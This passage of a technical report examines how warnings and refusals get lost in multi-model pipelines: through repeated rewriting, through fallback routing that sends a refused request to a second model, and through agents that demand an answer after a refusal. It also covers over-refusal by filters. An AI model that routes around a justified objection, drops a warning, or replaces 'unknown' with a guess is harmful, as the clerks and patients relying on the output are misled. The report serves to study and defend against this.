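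Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier Claude models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But larger and newer models aren't always more honest. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34% of responses, compared with 6% for the small Llama 3.1 model.

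It is less clear how well the results carry over from tools to upstream models, which none of these experiments tested directly. A tool usually returns rows or named fields, which code can count and compare. An upstream model might instead return a fluent paragraph about nine of a patient's twelve drugs. That paragraph is more like the half table than an error message, so a downstream model would probably accept it at least as readily as the table.

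Sehgal and colleagues observed a related failure between models. Their agent splits each investigation among several workers, which are separate model runs, and a worker's findings are passed on only if the worker sends them. Of 554 workers, 98 sent nothing, and the final stage could not distinguish them from workers that had searched and found nothing. About half of the workers had stopped exactly at their step limit, so some of the 98 may have run out of steps.

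*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested a chain of models for financial analysis in which each model received only the text from the one before it. Without any checks, 60.7% of invented claims remained in the final output. Checking that output reduced this only to 58.4%, because the later models had already turned the original figures into new ones. In one case, an analyst model calculated an 8.3% yearly increase from an invented starting figure. The revenue total would be just as hard to trace once a summariser had turned it into a growth rate. The insurer would need to compare the extractor's list with the file before the list goes to the summariser, while each entry can still be matched to a page.

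## What happens to a warning that several models rewrite in turn?

A warning can get through the code intact and still disappear, because each model writes a new text and keeps only what its own task calls for. Suppose the insurer's extractor has trouble reading a dose. In this invented example, the warning is gone after two rewrites:

| Stage | What the operator asked for | What the model wrote |
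|---|---|---|
| Extractor | A list of drugs | "Metformin, 500 or 850 mg twice a day. Page 88 is barely legible. Do not decide the claim on this dose." |
| Summariser | One page of facts | "Metformin, probably 500 mg twice a day." |
| Drafting model | A decision with reasons | "The patient takes 500 mg of metformin twice a day." |

Both later models followed their instructions. The summariser had to save space, and "probably" is a fair shorthand for a doubtful reading. The drafting model had to justify a decision, and mentioning doubt about the dose wouldn't have helped, so it left the doubt out, and the clerk now has no reason to open page 88.

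*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss in a web-search agent. The agent's confident final comparison could hide doubts about which founder the question meant and how the dates compared. A model that checks only the final answer cannot detect those doubts. According to *LProp* (2026), later steps may then treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise.

A single summary can be enough to cause this. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that models tended to overgeneralise scientific findings when summarising them. Claude models were an exception; their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The paper also cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more helpful but often overconfident or less able to hedge, so the operator's prompt may not be the only cause.

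### Which parts of a text survive

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) provide the most direct measurements of hedges in *Lost Before Translation*. They had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite a 195-word news article about library renovations 100 times in a row. Each rewrite was a fresh call that received only the previous text and an instruction to "share the important parts" with the next AI agent. They ran this 100-rewrite chain 100 times and tracked 26 details, such as names, sums, quotations and hedges.

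On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 rewrites. The city's name survived in every chain. About half of the hedges were gone after one rewrite. The text shrank to about 50 words, mostly because the model deleted details rather than replacing them.

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims turn into firm ones as models rewrite them. This article is weak evidence for that, because it contained only two tracked hedges, and the claims it attributed to people disappeared just as fast as the hedges did. Many chains may have dropped the doubtful claim altogether, which would be no better for an objection. The article's objector is a councilman who voted against the plan because he expected delays and cost overruns. Only 1% of people who read the final version could correctly identify him.

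In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain, and scored their certainty from 0 to 10. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 rewrites, all ten scored around 4.4, so the hesitant texts had become firmer and the emphatic ones milder.

If the same holds for warnings, the doubt about the dose in the extractor's note would become firmer, and the instruction "do not decide the claim" would become milder. The second prediction is a guess, because the sweetener texts contained no instruction to stop.

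A third experiment used social media posts that each expressed one emotion. After 100 rewrites, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious. Then the model received a slightly different instruction, to share the text with a human reader, and the figure fell to 27%. Most of the posts that changed now sounded hopeful. The share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59% at the same step. The final instruction hardly changed the facts in the news article, so the effect may be specific to tone. Still, it is a reason to check the last model in a pipeline, the one that writes for the clerk, even if the earlier models pass warnings on faithfully.

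Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each type of text and showed them either an original or the final version from a chain. Readers of the original news article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the rewritten one. Those who read the rewritten article did rate it as less informative, so they had some sense that material was missing.

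The sweetener texts showed no such sign. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the hesitant text's credibility at 3.78 before the rewrites and 4.42 after, and they judged its level of confidence more appropriate. The emphatic text also gained credibility, so readers may simply prefer moderate prose. Either way, a clerk is unlikely to notice from a summary's style that someone earlier in the chain had doubts.

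### Experiments that measured only facts

Other relay experiments don't measure hedges or warnings, but they help show when a chain loses information. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. One chain that went through Thai started with a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell and wrote off a passing car. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined instead, and by the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation.

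The factual accuracy score was the share of statements in the new text that the original supported. Accuracy fell slowly in chains through French and much faster in chains through Thai. In the most complex chain, with two models and four intermediate languages, the score fell to 0.054 after ten rounds. Each round took five translations, so the text had been rewritten 50 times, far more than in most pipelines.

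The score covers only the statements that remain, so a translation that dropped a warning would not score lower. Missing warnings could therefore have gone unnoticed even in the chains that scored well.

A stricter prompt and a lower temperature both reduced the damage. The prompt told the model not to add, omit or modify details. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level.

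Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, went further and told the model at every step to pass on everything. Each test message was a work handover with twelve invented facts, such as who owns a task, which deadline applies and what nobody may do. A model rewrote the message six times, each time seeing only the previous version. Another model then answered twelve questions from the final version, so a missing fact did count as a loss here.

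DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stronger of the two models tested, still had at least 97.3% of the facts after six rewrites in all five message formats. What little it lost went mostly at the first step, when it converted the original prose into the required format. It did no worse when it also had to analyse the message before passing it on. A second model with only 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format:

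| Format, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Facts kept after one rewrite (%) | Facts kept after six (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to convey every fact exactly | 96 | 82 |
| JSON with fixed fields | 80 | 75 |

With the JSON format, the small model lost a fifth of the facts at the start but then preserved the rest fairly well. With DeepSeek, choosing between JSON and precisely instructed prose made little difference, and the prose was shorter.

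Different instructions are the most likely reason these results differ so much from those for the library article, where 34% of details survived, although the models and texts also differ. Zeng's models had to repeat everything, while Gemini had to choose what was important. Zeng interprets the contrast similarly, as a difference between copying a message and transforming it. The insurer's pipeline is closer to Ghafouri and Ferrara's setup because a summariser is meant to leave things out.

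Zeng's twelve facts included constraints and prohibitions, the closest thing to a warning in the experiment. However, the scores combine these with names and numbers, and they measure only whether a model could find the prohibition in the final message when asked about it, not whether a model working on a task would have obeyed it.

### Warnings that remain but no longer stop anything

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to objections specifically. In one example, an employee wants to send a vendor a document before a deadline, but company policy requires a security review first, and the approval is missing. A reviewing model spots the problem, but the handover note calls the approval "a formality", and the model that acts on the note sends the document.

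The main experiment had 1,296 such cases across six model configurations. In every one, the reviewing model had correctly identified the obstacle. A handover note then went to an executing model, which couldn't see the full policy and had to choose an action. Sun and colleagues counted an obstacle as deactivated if the note presented it as a mere caveat, deferred it, omitted it or left out details needed to act on it. In a smaller set of tests, they compared several ways of condensing the note:

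| How the obstacle was passed on | Deactivated (%) | Forbidden action taken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copied forward directly | 0 | 0 |
| Light summary | 25 | 0 |
| Normal handover | 100 | 54 |
| Compressed over several steps | 100 | 83 |

A note can therefore lose part of an objection without visible harm at first. The light summaries had already damaged a quarter of the objections, but an operator who checked only the final actions would have found nothing wrong.

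The type of damage matters as well as the amount. In the main experiment, compression over several steps deactivated 97.2% of the obstacles and led to a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Notes that deferred responsibility for the obstacle deactivated fewer obstacles (76.7%) but led to a forbidden action more often (60.8% of cases).

When Sun and colleagues added an explicit stop label to damaged notes, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 81.2% to zero. Adding only the unmet condition, such as the missing approval, reduced it only to 73.4%. This suggests that "do not decide the claim" is the part of the extractor's warning to preserve, and that "page 88 is barely legible" would do little by itself. The repairs could also change the note's status fields and recommended action, so the label may not account for the whole drop.

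These percentages don't show how often objections fail in practice. The researchers chose conditions that put pressure on the objection, such as an existing plan or repeated assurances that the risk was low, and they simulated the several steps of compression within a single response. They also told the executing model to treat the note as authoritative and not to let caveats block an action. When they told it to check for authorisation instead, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the notes were just as damaged. But many models will ignore a mere caveat without being told to, as they did with the search tool's soft warning.

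An agent can do the same thing to its own notes. When a long task fills the context window, many agents replace the earlier history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that these summaries keep what the agent could reread from disk but drop some of the rules it couldn't. In the insurer's case, the agent could reopen page 88, but if the instruction not to decide had arrived only in a message and the summary dropped it, the agent could not recover it.

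Rewriting can also broaden an objection. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes an agent whose summary turned a rejection into an approval requirement that the record did not contain. A claims agent that did this might delay payments for a reason nobody had given.

### When later models can still see the original

Passing text from model to model doesn't always make it worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains in which three models answered the same question in turn, on topics from photosynthesis to black holes. A score for unsupported content, where lower is better, fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the third. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

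Each of these models received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, so a later model could restore something the previous one had dropped. This may be why the result is much better than in the financial-analysis chain from *The Hallucination Snowball*, where each model received only the previous text and most of the invented claims survived. The insurer's drafting model likewise has only the summary.

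The improvement is also partly due to which model came last. In the main runs, each model's average score equals the average for its position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. Llama 3 may simply write fewer unsupported claims. In a separate test that varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. Those scores are still better than the 0.418 GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first, so later models seem to improve the text, but by about 0.09 instead of 0.15.

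Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one model to the next. The later model corrected or weakened 54.6% of them and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4% and overcorrected another 3.8%, meaning it distorted or needlessly removed something correct. The researchers didn't track warnings, so we don't know how many were deleted. A later model trying to remove doubtful material could easily delete a remark about a doubtful dose.

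### The same loss in ordinary code

Components other than models also shorten messages. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, at least 28 error signals never reached a person in a form they could act on, and some of them disappeared in ordinary code.

In one case, a daily audit ran hundreds of checks and printed a summary. Simplified, the code that wrote the summary looked like this:

```
failed = [c for c in checks if c.status == "fail"]
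if not failed:
    print("all invariants hold")
```

A check that crashed had the status "error", not "fail", so the code didn't count it, and the audit looked cleaner as more checks crashed. In a related case, 67 checks had their code in a field that the program didn't read, so they ran as empty programs and passed every time for months.

Another error did reach Wu, but without its cause. An evening digest failed two days in a row because daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup provider. The message changed at each step on the way:

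| Component | What it passed on |
|---|---|
| Provider | An error whose text gave the cause |
| Adapter | An HTTP 502 error, with the cause still in the body |
| Proxy | The error line only, because it never read the body |
| Client | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

Each step was reasonable, since programmers often reduce an error to a code and a short phrase. But the person at the end couldn't tell from "Bad Gateway" that the fix was to buy more quota or move the daytime jobs. Wu now requires every layer to keep the original cause. This is easier to enforce in code than in a model's summary, because a programmer can test that the code passes the text through unchanged.

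In the study's longest failure, a backup didn't work for 60 days. The operating system had denied the fault-finding tools access to the disk, and they returned nothing, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. Wu's tools now report separately when the system denies them access.

### How quickly would a warning decay?

Suppose that each model keeps a warning with probability p, and that one model's choice doesn't affect the next. The chance that the warning survives n rewrites is then

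```
p^n
```

If each rewrite preserves a warning with probability p = 0.9, the warning survives four rewrites with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66, so the pipeline would lose about a third of its warnings. The extractor's warning goes through only two rewrites before it reaches the clerk, so its probability of surviving is 0.81. If code copies the warning in a separate field and no model rewrites it, p is 1, and the warning survives any number of stages.

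The 0.9 figure is illustrative, but it is close to one measured result. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) examined how well models preserve a note that nobody has verified a claim of authorisation. Summarisers dropped the "unverified" status completely in 10–13% of 60 outputs. Including outputs that only weakened it raises the figure to 17%, and at that rate just 47% of warnings would survive four rewrites intact.

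Models that compress notes for an agent's memory did much worse, losing the status in 36% to 90% of cases. Even the best of them lost it about as often as four summarisers in a row that each keep it 90% of the time. All five were small open-weight models, and a larger one might do better.

The formula assumes that every warning has the same chance of being dropped at every step, which is often wrong because some warnings are easier to keep than others. In an extreme case, models might always keep nine warnings out of ten and drop the tenth. The first rewrite would still keep 90% of the warnings, but after four rewrites 90% would remain instead of 66%.

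The library article shows a pattern of this kind. Only about nine of its 26 details remained after the first 20 rewrites, and 8.8 remained after 100. If the chains had reached 8.8 by losing details at a constant rate, about 21 would have remained after the first 20. In such a pipeline, the first rewrite deserves the most attention.

The formula can also be too optimistic. Each rewrite may weaken the warning and make the next model more likely to drop it, as when "do not decide the claim" shrinks to "probably". If the chance of keeping it fell from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 over four rewrites, only 30% of warnings would survive. A single bad stage can have the same effect, like the final rewrite that turned anxious posts hopeful. The formula also doesn't account for lost warnings that may come back if a later model can read the original file. To measure the actual survival rate, the insurer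 would have to put known warnings into test claims and look for them after each stage.

The copied field is safe only while code does the copying. When Zeng's small model had to write the message out again as JSON, it lost a fifth of the facts at the first step, despite the fixed fields. Copying also preserves mistakes, so a false warning would reach the clerk as reliably as a true one.

The field must also hold enough detail to be useful. As *LProp* points out, a confidence score doesn't convey the alternatives behind it. If the insurer's code passed on only "confidence: 0.6" for the metformin entry, the clerk would know the dose was doubtful, but not that the other possible reading was 850 mg or that page 88 was the one to check.

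## What happens to an objection when the request is sent to another model?

An operator can set up fallback, so that the pipeline sends a refused request to a second model instead of passing the refusal on. Operators also use fallback for outages, as with the backup model that returned empty verdicts to the security team. Anthropic recommends fallback for refusals as an alternative to showing them to users.

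Falling back to a second model supplies an answer that would otherwise be missing if the first model was wrong to refuse. But the second model's answer can hide a real problem with the claim from the clerk, even though the first model had noticed it.

### How Anthropic's fallback works

Suppose the insurer's extractor is Claude Fable 5, and one page of a claim file is a report from an infectious-disease laboratory. Anthropic offers a beta feature called server-side fallback, which works in four steps:

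1. The insurer's code sends the page with a setting called `fallbacks`, which holds either the word "default" or a list of up to three models.
2. Fable 5's safety filter declines the page.
3. The API runs the same request on a second model. In default mode, Anthropic chooses that model according to the refusal category. Otherwise, the API tries the models on the insurer's list in order.
4. The code receives one response, which contains the second model's answer.

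Anthropic, whose filter refused the request, also decides which models the insurer can put on its list. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, Opus 5 only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5.

Only a filter's refusal sends the request to another model. If Fable 5 is overloaded or its server fails, the code gets the usual error. The refusal stands if Anthropic recommends no fallback for its category, as with requests to reproduce a model's private reasoning. The insurer could trigger that filter by adding a "reasoning" field to its form. In such cases, Anthropic tells developers to correct the prompt instead of trying another model.

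Fallback can also fail if the second model is overloaded. The API then returns the original refusal and may name a model to try directly. Batch jobs don't support server-side fallback, so the insurer would have to collect the refused pages afterwards and resubmit them. The same laboratory report could get an answer during the day and a refusal in the overnight batch.

### What the rest of the pipeline can see

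Trimmed and reordered, and with an invented answer, the response to the laboratory report might look like this:

```
HTTP 200
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4-8",
  "content": [
    {"type": "fallback",
     "trigger": {"category": "bio", "type": "refusal"},
     "from": {"model": "claude-fable-5"},
     "to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"}},
    {"type": "text", "text": "Diagnosis: typhoid fever ..."}
  ],
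  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "stop_details": null
}
```

The response names the model that answered, and a marker in the content shows where one model handed over to the other. A separate usage log lists every attempt. But the stop reason is `end_turn`, as for any finished answer, so code that checks the stop reason for refusals misses this one. Code that takes only the text also skips the marker, so the summariser receives a diagnosis with no sign that a filter declined the page.

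Code that reads the marker gets the refusal's category, but not the sentence of explanation that accompanies an ordinary refusal. UK AISI states in its documentation for Inspect that the API doesn't report the category after a fallback either, but this is probably out of date, because Anthropic's current format has a field for the category.

Only a refusal by the filter triggers fallback, so model-written refusals still go to the summariser as ordinary text. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about how the API marks these refusals, although this doesn't affect fallback. A billing guide gives them the stop reason `refusal`, while the guide to streaming refusals lists them as standard text.

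The second model can also decline in prose. Anthropic's sample code counts a request as served by fallback if a fallback model ran and the final stop reason isn't `refusal`. If Opus 4.8 declines and the API marks its reply as ordinary text, the code still counts the request as served by fallback.

Constellation Research quotes Anthropic as promising that people using its own apps will see a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. In a pipeline, the operator has to build an equivalent notice and label.

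Inspect records both the requested model and the one that answered, counts the fallbacks in each test run, and puts a badge on every affected model call in its viewer. Without such a record, a researcher could attribute a score to Fable 5 that came partly from Opus 4.8's answers.

Anthropic advises operators to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert for a gap between the two counts. The alert only catches refusals that no fallback model answered. If Fable 5's filter declined all the insurer's laboratory reports and Opus 4.8 read them all, the counts would match and no alert would go off. To detect this, the insurer would also have to track the number of fallbacks, preferably for each type of document.

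### When Anthropic hid a safeguard

Anthropic initially gave users no record of when one safeguard was applied. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety documentation disclosed that requests about developing advanced AI models were treated differently. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a silent switch to a less capable model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the documentation as saying that the model would "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user.

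Researchers objected, and Anthropic changed the policy the day after the release. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to build because they have to withstand probing. Invisible ones can target requests more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. This helps users whose harmless requests the filter would otherwise have stopped. But if a hidden safeguard degrades an answer, no component in a pipeline can detect it, and the operator may spend days looking for a fault in its own code. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

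### Later turns and half-finished answers

For about an hour after a refusal triggers a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the model that answered, if those requests also have fallback enabled. This saves the operator from paying for attempts that the filter would probably decline again. In Anthropic's apps, the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes the model back.

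Suppose the clerk asks a chat assistant ten questions about a claim within an hour. The first question quotes the laboratory report, so Fable 5's filter declines it and Opus 4.8 answers. The other nine are about a broken arm, and Opus 4.8 will probably answer those too. Those nine responses contain no marker, because no model declined the questions. A program that counts markers would therefore report one fallback, even if Opus 4.8 wrote all ten answers. The model name and the usage log would show the true number.

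Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so the API may try Fable 5 again at any point. An operator who wants to know which model wrote an answer has to check every response. The insurer's extraction stage is less exposed because it sends each page as a separate request.

Refusals that arrive partway through an answer are harder to handle. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output of a refused request. But if the code streams the answer, receiving the text piece by piece, server-side fallback keeps the partial output and the second model continues from it. The instruction to discard probably applies only when the response ends in a refusal, leaving the text unfinished. If a second model completes the answer, the text is whole, but two models wrote it.

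For example, Fable 5 might list seven drugs before the filter stops it, and Opus 4.8 might add the other five. The API passes only Fable 5's text to Opus 4.8, without its private reasoning or any tool calls. If Fable 5 had noted in its reasoning that the eighth drug seemed to belong to another patient, but hadn't yet written this in its answer, Opus 4.8 wouldn't receive the note. A program that reads only the text would find no sign in the finished list that two models wrote it.

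Without streaming, the API drops the first seven drugs and has Opus 4.8 answer from the beginning. This loses the same reasoning, but one model reads the whole page. Not streaming is the better choice for the insurer's extractor, which doesn't need to show text as it is generated.

Developers who write their own retry can sometimes choose whether the second model continues the partial output or starts over. A field in the refusal indicates whether the second model can continue. Continuing isn't possible if the request requires a particular output format, as the insurer's requests might.

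### Fallback between developers

Routing software can also send a refused request to another company's model. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes separate gateway settings for content-policy errors, requests that exceed the context window, and all other errors. In its example for content-policy errors, the gateway resends requests that fail on an OpenAI model on Azure to one of Anthropic's Claude models.

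Here the operator chooses the second model, and the developer whose filter refused the request has no part in the choice. LiteLLM skips the second model if the caller doesn't have permission to use it. This enforces the operator's own access rules but doesn't assess whether the refusal was justified. An operator can also turn fallback off for a single request or for all requests made with a particular key. The insurer might do so if its agreement with patients lets only one AI company process their records.

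LiteLLM's documentation describes errors as the trigger for a fallback, but Anthropic's API returns refusals with a success status. An insurer that uses LiteLLM with Claude should test whether a refusal starts the fallback.

Switching to another developer's model can also remove some of the first model's earlier reasoning. Some services encrypt a model's reasoning and return it so that the model can use it on the next turn. Another company's model can't decrypt it, so LiteLLM removes it before the fallback. LiteLLM keeps the readable summary that OpenAI's Responses interface provides, but drops Claude's reasoning blocks entirely, and the second model then "reasons fresh". If Claude had concluded two turns earlier that a file contained another patient's results, the new model would learn of this only if Claude had written it in a visible answer.

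Each row in LiteLLM's spending log shows how many fallbacks LiteLLM attempted and which model the caller originally requested, so the operator can later tell fallback answers from direct ones. Neither field gives the reason for the fallback. A refusal and a rate limit can therefore leave the same entry, and the operator would need other records to tell them apart.

### Agents that reassign a task or demand another answer

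In multi-agent systems, a coordinating model often decides what to do about a failure. *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator that exchanges messages with a web agent, a document agent and a coding agent. In one case, the web agent reported that it could not find when someone had added a label to a software bug report. The coordinator told the coding agent that the web agent had failed to retrieve the date from the page, and asked it to fetch the record with code. The coding agent retrieved the record.

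Ren and colleagues' coordinator and Anthropic's fallback both bring in a second model, but Anthropic's API sends it the same request without adding the reason for the refusal. The coordinator included the reason for the failure in its new instruction, so the coding agent could try a different method. Reassigning the task also made sense because the web agent lacked a tool and had not objected to the task.

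A system can reassign a task only if it detects that the result is incomplete. Ren and colleagues compare their system with OWL, which follows a fixed workflow. When OWL's web agent had to list the winners of the television show *Survivor* with their birth dates, it found all the names but not all the dates. It marked the task as successful, and the later stages continued with the incomplete list. In Ren and colleagues' system, the coordinator detected the missing dates and required a complete list.

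Ren and colleagues' system and OWL each got 64.2% of 165 general tasks right when all their agents used a strong model. When the worker agents used a weaker model, Ren and colleagues' system still got 63.6% right, while OWL fell to 55.2%. These scores reflect everything the coordinator does, so they don't show how much reassignment contributed.

*ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a research system that answers difficult questions by searching the web. If the coordinating model's final answer is a refusal, the code sends it back with a demand for a definite answer, up to three times. If the result is still a refusal or is empty, the code gives the model one more turn to commit to its best-supported candidate answer.

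The results show why a developer might want this. In a run with GPT-5 on 1,266 questions, Yoon and colleagues sorted the 335 failures by the form of the final reply:

| Final reply | Failures |
|---|---|
| A definite but wrong answer | 169 |
| No definite answer | 106 |
| A near miss, such as a year slightly off | 30 |
| A short refusal before any search | 30 |

When the system gave no definite answer, its records contained the correct one 56% of the time. Pressing for an answer could recover some of these. Guessing carries no penalty in this benchmark, because every question has an answer and a refusal scores no better than a wrong guess. But a wrong guess can harm an insurer, and the same rule could lead the system to replace "the file doesn't state the dose" with a guessed dose.

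Most failures in such systems are unrelated to refusals. Of 634 subtasks that ended in an error in the same run, 575 failed because of network or provider problems and only 27 because of filters or refusals. Retrying is usually the right response, so a programmer may make the system retry after every failure, which would also override the occasional objection.

### When should a second model answer?

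Anthropic defends fallback partly by arguing that its filters also stop harmless work. When it launched Fable 5, it deliberately made the filters cautious and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, although an insurer that processes medical files could see a much higher rate. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions among users' concerns about Fable 5.

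Similarly, a filter on the service through which Yoon and colleagues used Anthropic's models blocked some harmless benchmark questions, for instance because a name resembled personal data. Their code sent these questions to Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model in the study, so that the system could still answer.

Anthropic also sets safeguards for each model and category according to what the model can do. A refusal by Fable 5's filter therefore doesn't mean that no model should answer. Fable 5 is good enough at biology that Anthropic worries about misuse, but copying a test result from a lab report doesn't take that level of skill.

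These are good arguments for fallback after a classifier refusal. The classifier checks whether a request belongs to a risky area, not whether the insurance claim is sound, so the second model's answer is unlikely to hide an objection to the claim. A weaker model may give the insurer a less accurate list, so it's worth recording which model wrote it. An operator should still look into repeated refusals in one category, because some may be justified.

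A model may write a refusal because it detected something in the task. Suppose the extractor declines a page because the test results seem to belong to two different patients. If the operator's code tries another model after every refusal, the second model might miss the mix-up and return a tidy list. The clerk would then get the list, and the system would report success.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each model notices a mix-up and objects with probability q, independently of the others, and the code accepts the first answer it gets. The objection then survives k models only if all of them raise it, which has the probability

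```
q^k
```

With q = 0.8, one model stops 80% of the mixed-up pages, two in a row stop 64%, and three stop 51%. Adding models makes the pipeline worse at catching the problem because only one model has to miss it for the pipeline to produce an answer.

Needless refusals shrink in the same way, which is why fallback is attractive. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pages are mixed up and each model needlessly refuses 5% of the rest. The first model refuses about 58 pages, 8 of them rightly. A second model would answer about 47 of the 50 needless refusals, but also one or two of the 8 mixed-up pages. An operator would see a great improvement and could easily overlook those one or two. (The figures are invented, and real models tend to make similar mistakes, so both effects would probably be smaller.)

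Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some evidence that a model's own refusals can be inconsistent. The internet company used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in more than fifty of its own code repositories. The version it used lacked the additional safeguards of publicly available models, so the refusals came from the model itself. On one project, the model first refused to look for flaws, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's setup, although the code was identical. Identical requests could also produce different results on different runs.

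This makes any single response, whether a refusal or an answer, weaker evidence of whether something is wrong with the task, so it doesn't justify always preferring the answer. Cloudflare concludes that the model's refusals are too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary, and that generally available models with these abilities need additional safeguards. It gives examples but no counts, and all the examples come from security research, where the same work can help defenders or attackers. An objection about two patients' results on one page may be more consistent, because it depends on a fact that anyone can check against the file.

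The insurer could therefore let Anthropic's fallback handle refusals by the filter, and treat written refusals according to their reason. If the first model couldn't open a scanned page, another model can try. If the first model gave a reason to doubt the page, the code could send a second model both the page and the objection and ask it to check that point, much as Ren and colleagues' coordinator passed on the web agent's report. The code should keep the objection alongside the second model's answer, whatever it is, because agreement between two models doesn't prove that the results belong to one patient.

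## Which designs bring an objection to a person who can act on it?

An objection is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the work, while there is still time to stop it. A pipeline has to meet four conditions for this to happen reliably:

1. The response marks the objection as one, so that code can tell it apart from an answer or a crash.
2. The objection travels in a channel that later stages do not rewrite.
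3. It goes to a named recipient.
4. That recipient can stop or change the work.

The insurer's pipeline already meets the last condition, because the clerk can decline to sign, but it meets none of the others. The extractor's warning is ordinary text, two models rewrite it, and nobody is assigned to look for it.

### Who can do what

The right recipient depends on the problem.

| Recipient | In the insurer's case | Can | Can't |
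|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The engineers who run the pipeline | Halt the pipeline, change prompts and forms, switch models | Tell whose test results are on a page |
| End user | The clerk | Hold one claim, open the file, phone the hospital | Fix an extractor that keeps refusing |
| Component's developer | Developer X | Correct a filter or model that refuses wrongly | Decide the claim |
| Person affected | The patient | Supply a missing record, contest the decision | React to an objection nobody mentions |

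A doubtful dose should go to the clerk, while a series of refused laboratory reports should go to the engineers, who can raise the problem with the developer. The patient is often the most likely to notice that a diagnosis belongs to someone else, but usually hears from the insurer only after the decision.

An operator that configures every agent itself can arrange all this fairly easily. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) analyse this setting in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, and even there they list information loss between agents among the main ways such systems fail. When the stages belong to different companies, those companies need a shared protocol for objections.

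### Task states in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol that lets one company's agent delegate work to another's. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026, as Ghumare (2026) recounts in *A2A v1.0*. Each task has a state. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines nine, of which these four matter most here:

| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
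| Completed | The task finished successfully | No |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | No |
| Rejected | The agent decided not to perform the task | No |
| Input required | The agent needs more input from the user | Yes |

An agent can reject a task at the outset or later, once it determines that it "can't or won't proceed". The status also has room for a message, so the reason can travel outside the payload. Suppose the insurer's extractor is an A2A agent and finds two patient numbers on a page of blood results. Trimmed, its status might look like this:

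```
{
  "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
    "parts": [{"text": "Page 140 shows two patient
                        numbers. Whose results are these?"}]
  }
}
```

"Input required" suits this case better than "rejected", because the extractor can finish the task once someone answers.

The insurer's code, the client in this exchange, can still lose the objection. Ghumare's sample client treats all four of the protocol's final states alike and discards the task's ID. That works for deciding when to stop listening, but a client that checks nothing else would handle a rejection as a finished task with no results. If the client ignores "input required", the task waits and the claim is late, but nobody has decided it using the wrong patient's blood test.

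An agent may also reply with a plain message instead of a task. The client has to treat that message as a complete answer, and a refusal sent this way has no state.

Implementations differ too. Corti sells AI agents for healthcare, and its *Task lifecycle* says that one of its two interfaces reports "rejected" as "failed", with a descriptive message. Code that retries every failure would therefore retry a refusal. Corti also uses "rejected" when an account has run out of credit or a configuration is faulty, so the state doesn't always indicate an objection.

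"Input required" does not guarantee that a person gets involved, either. In A2A, the "user" role covers any message from the client, and the client may be a coordinating model that makes up an answer.

### Errors and questions in the Model Context Protocol

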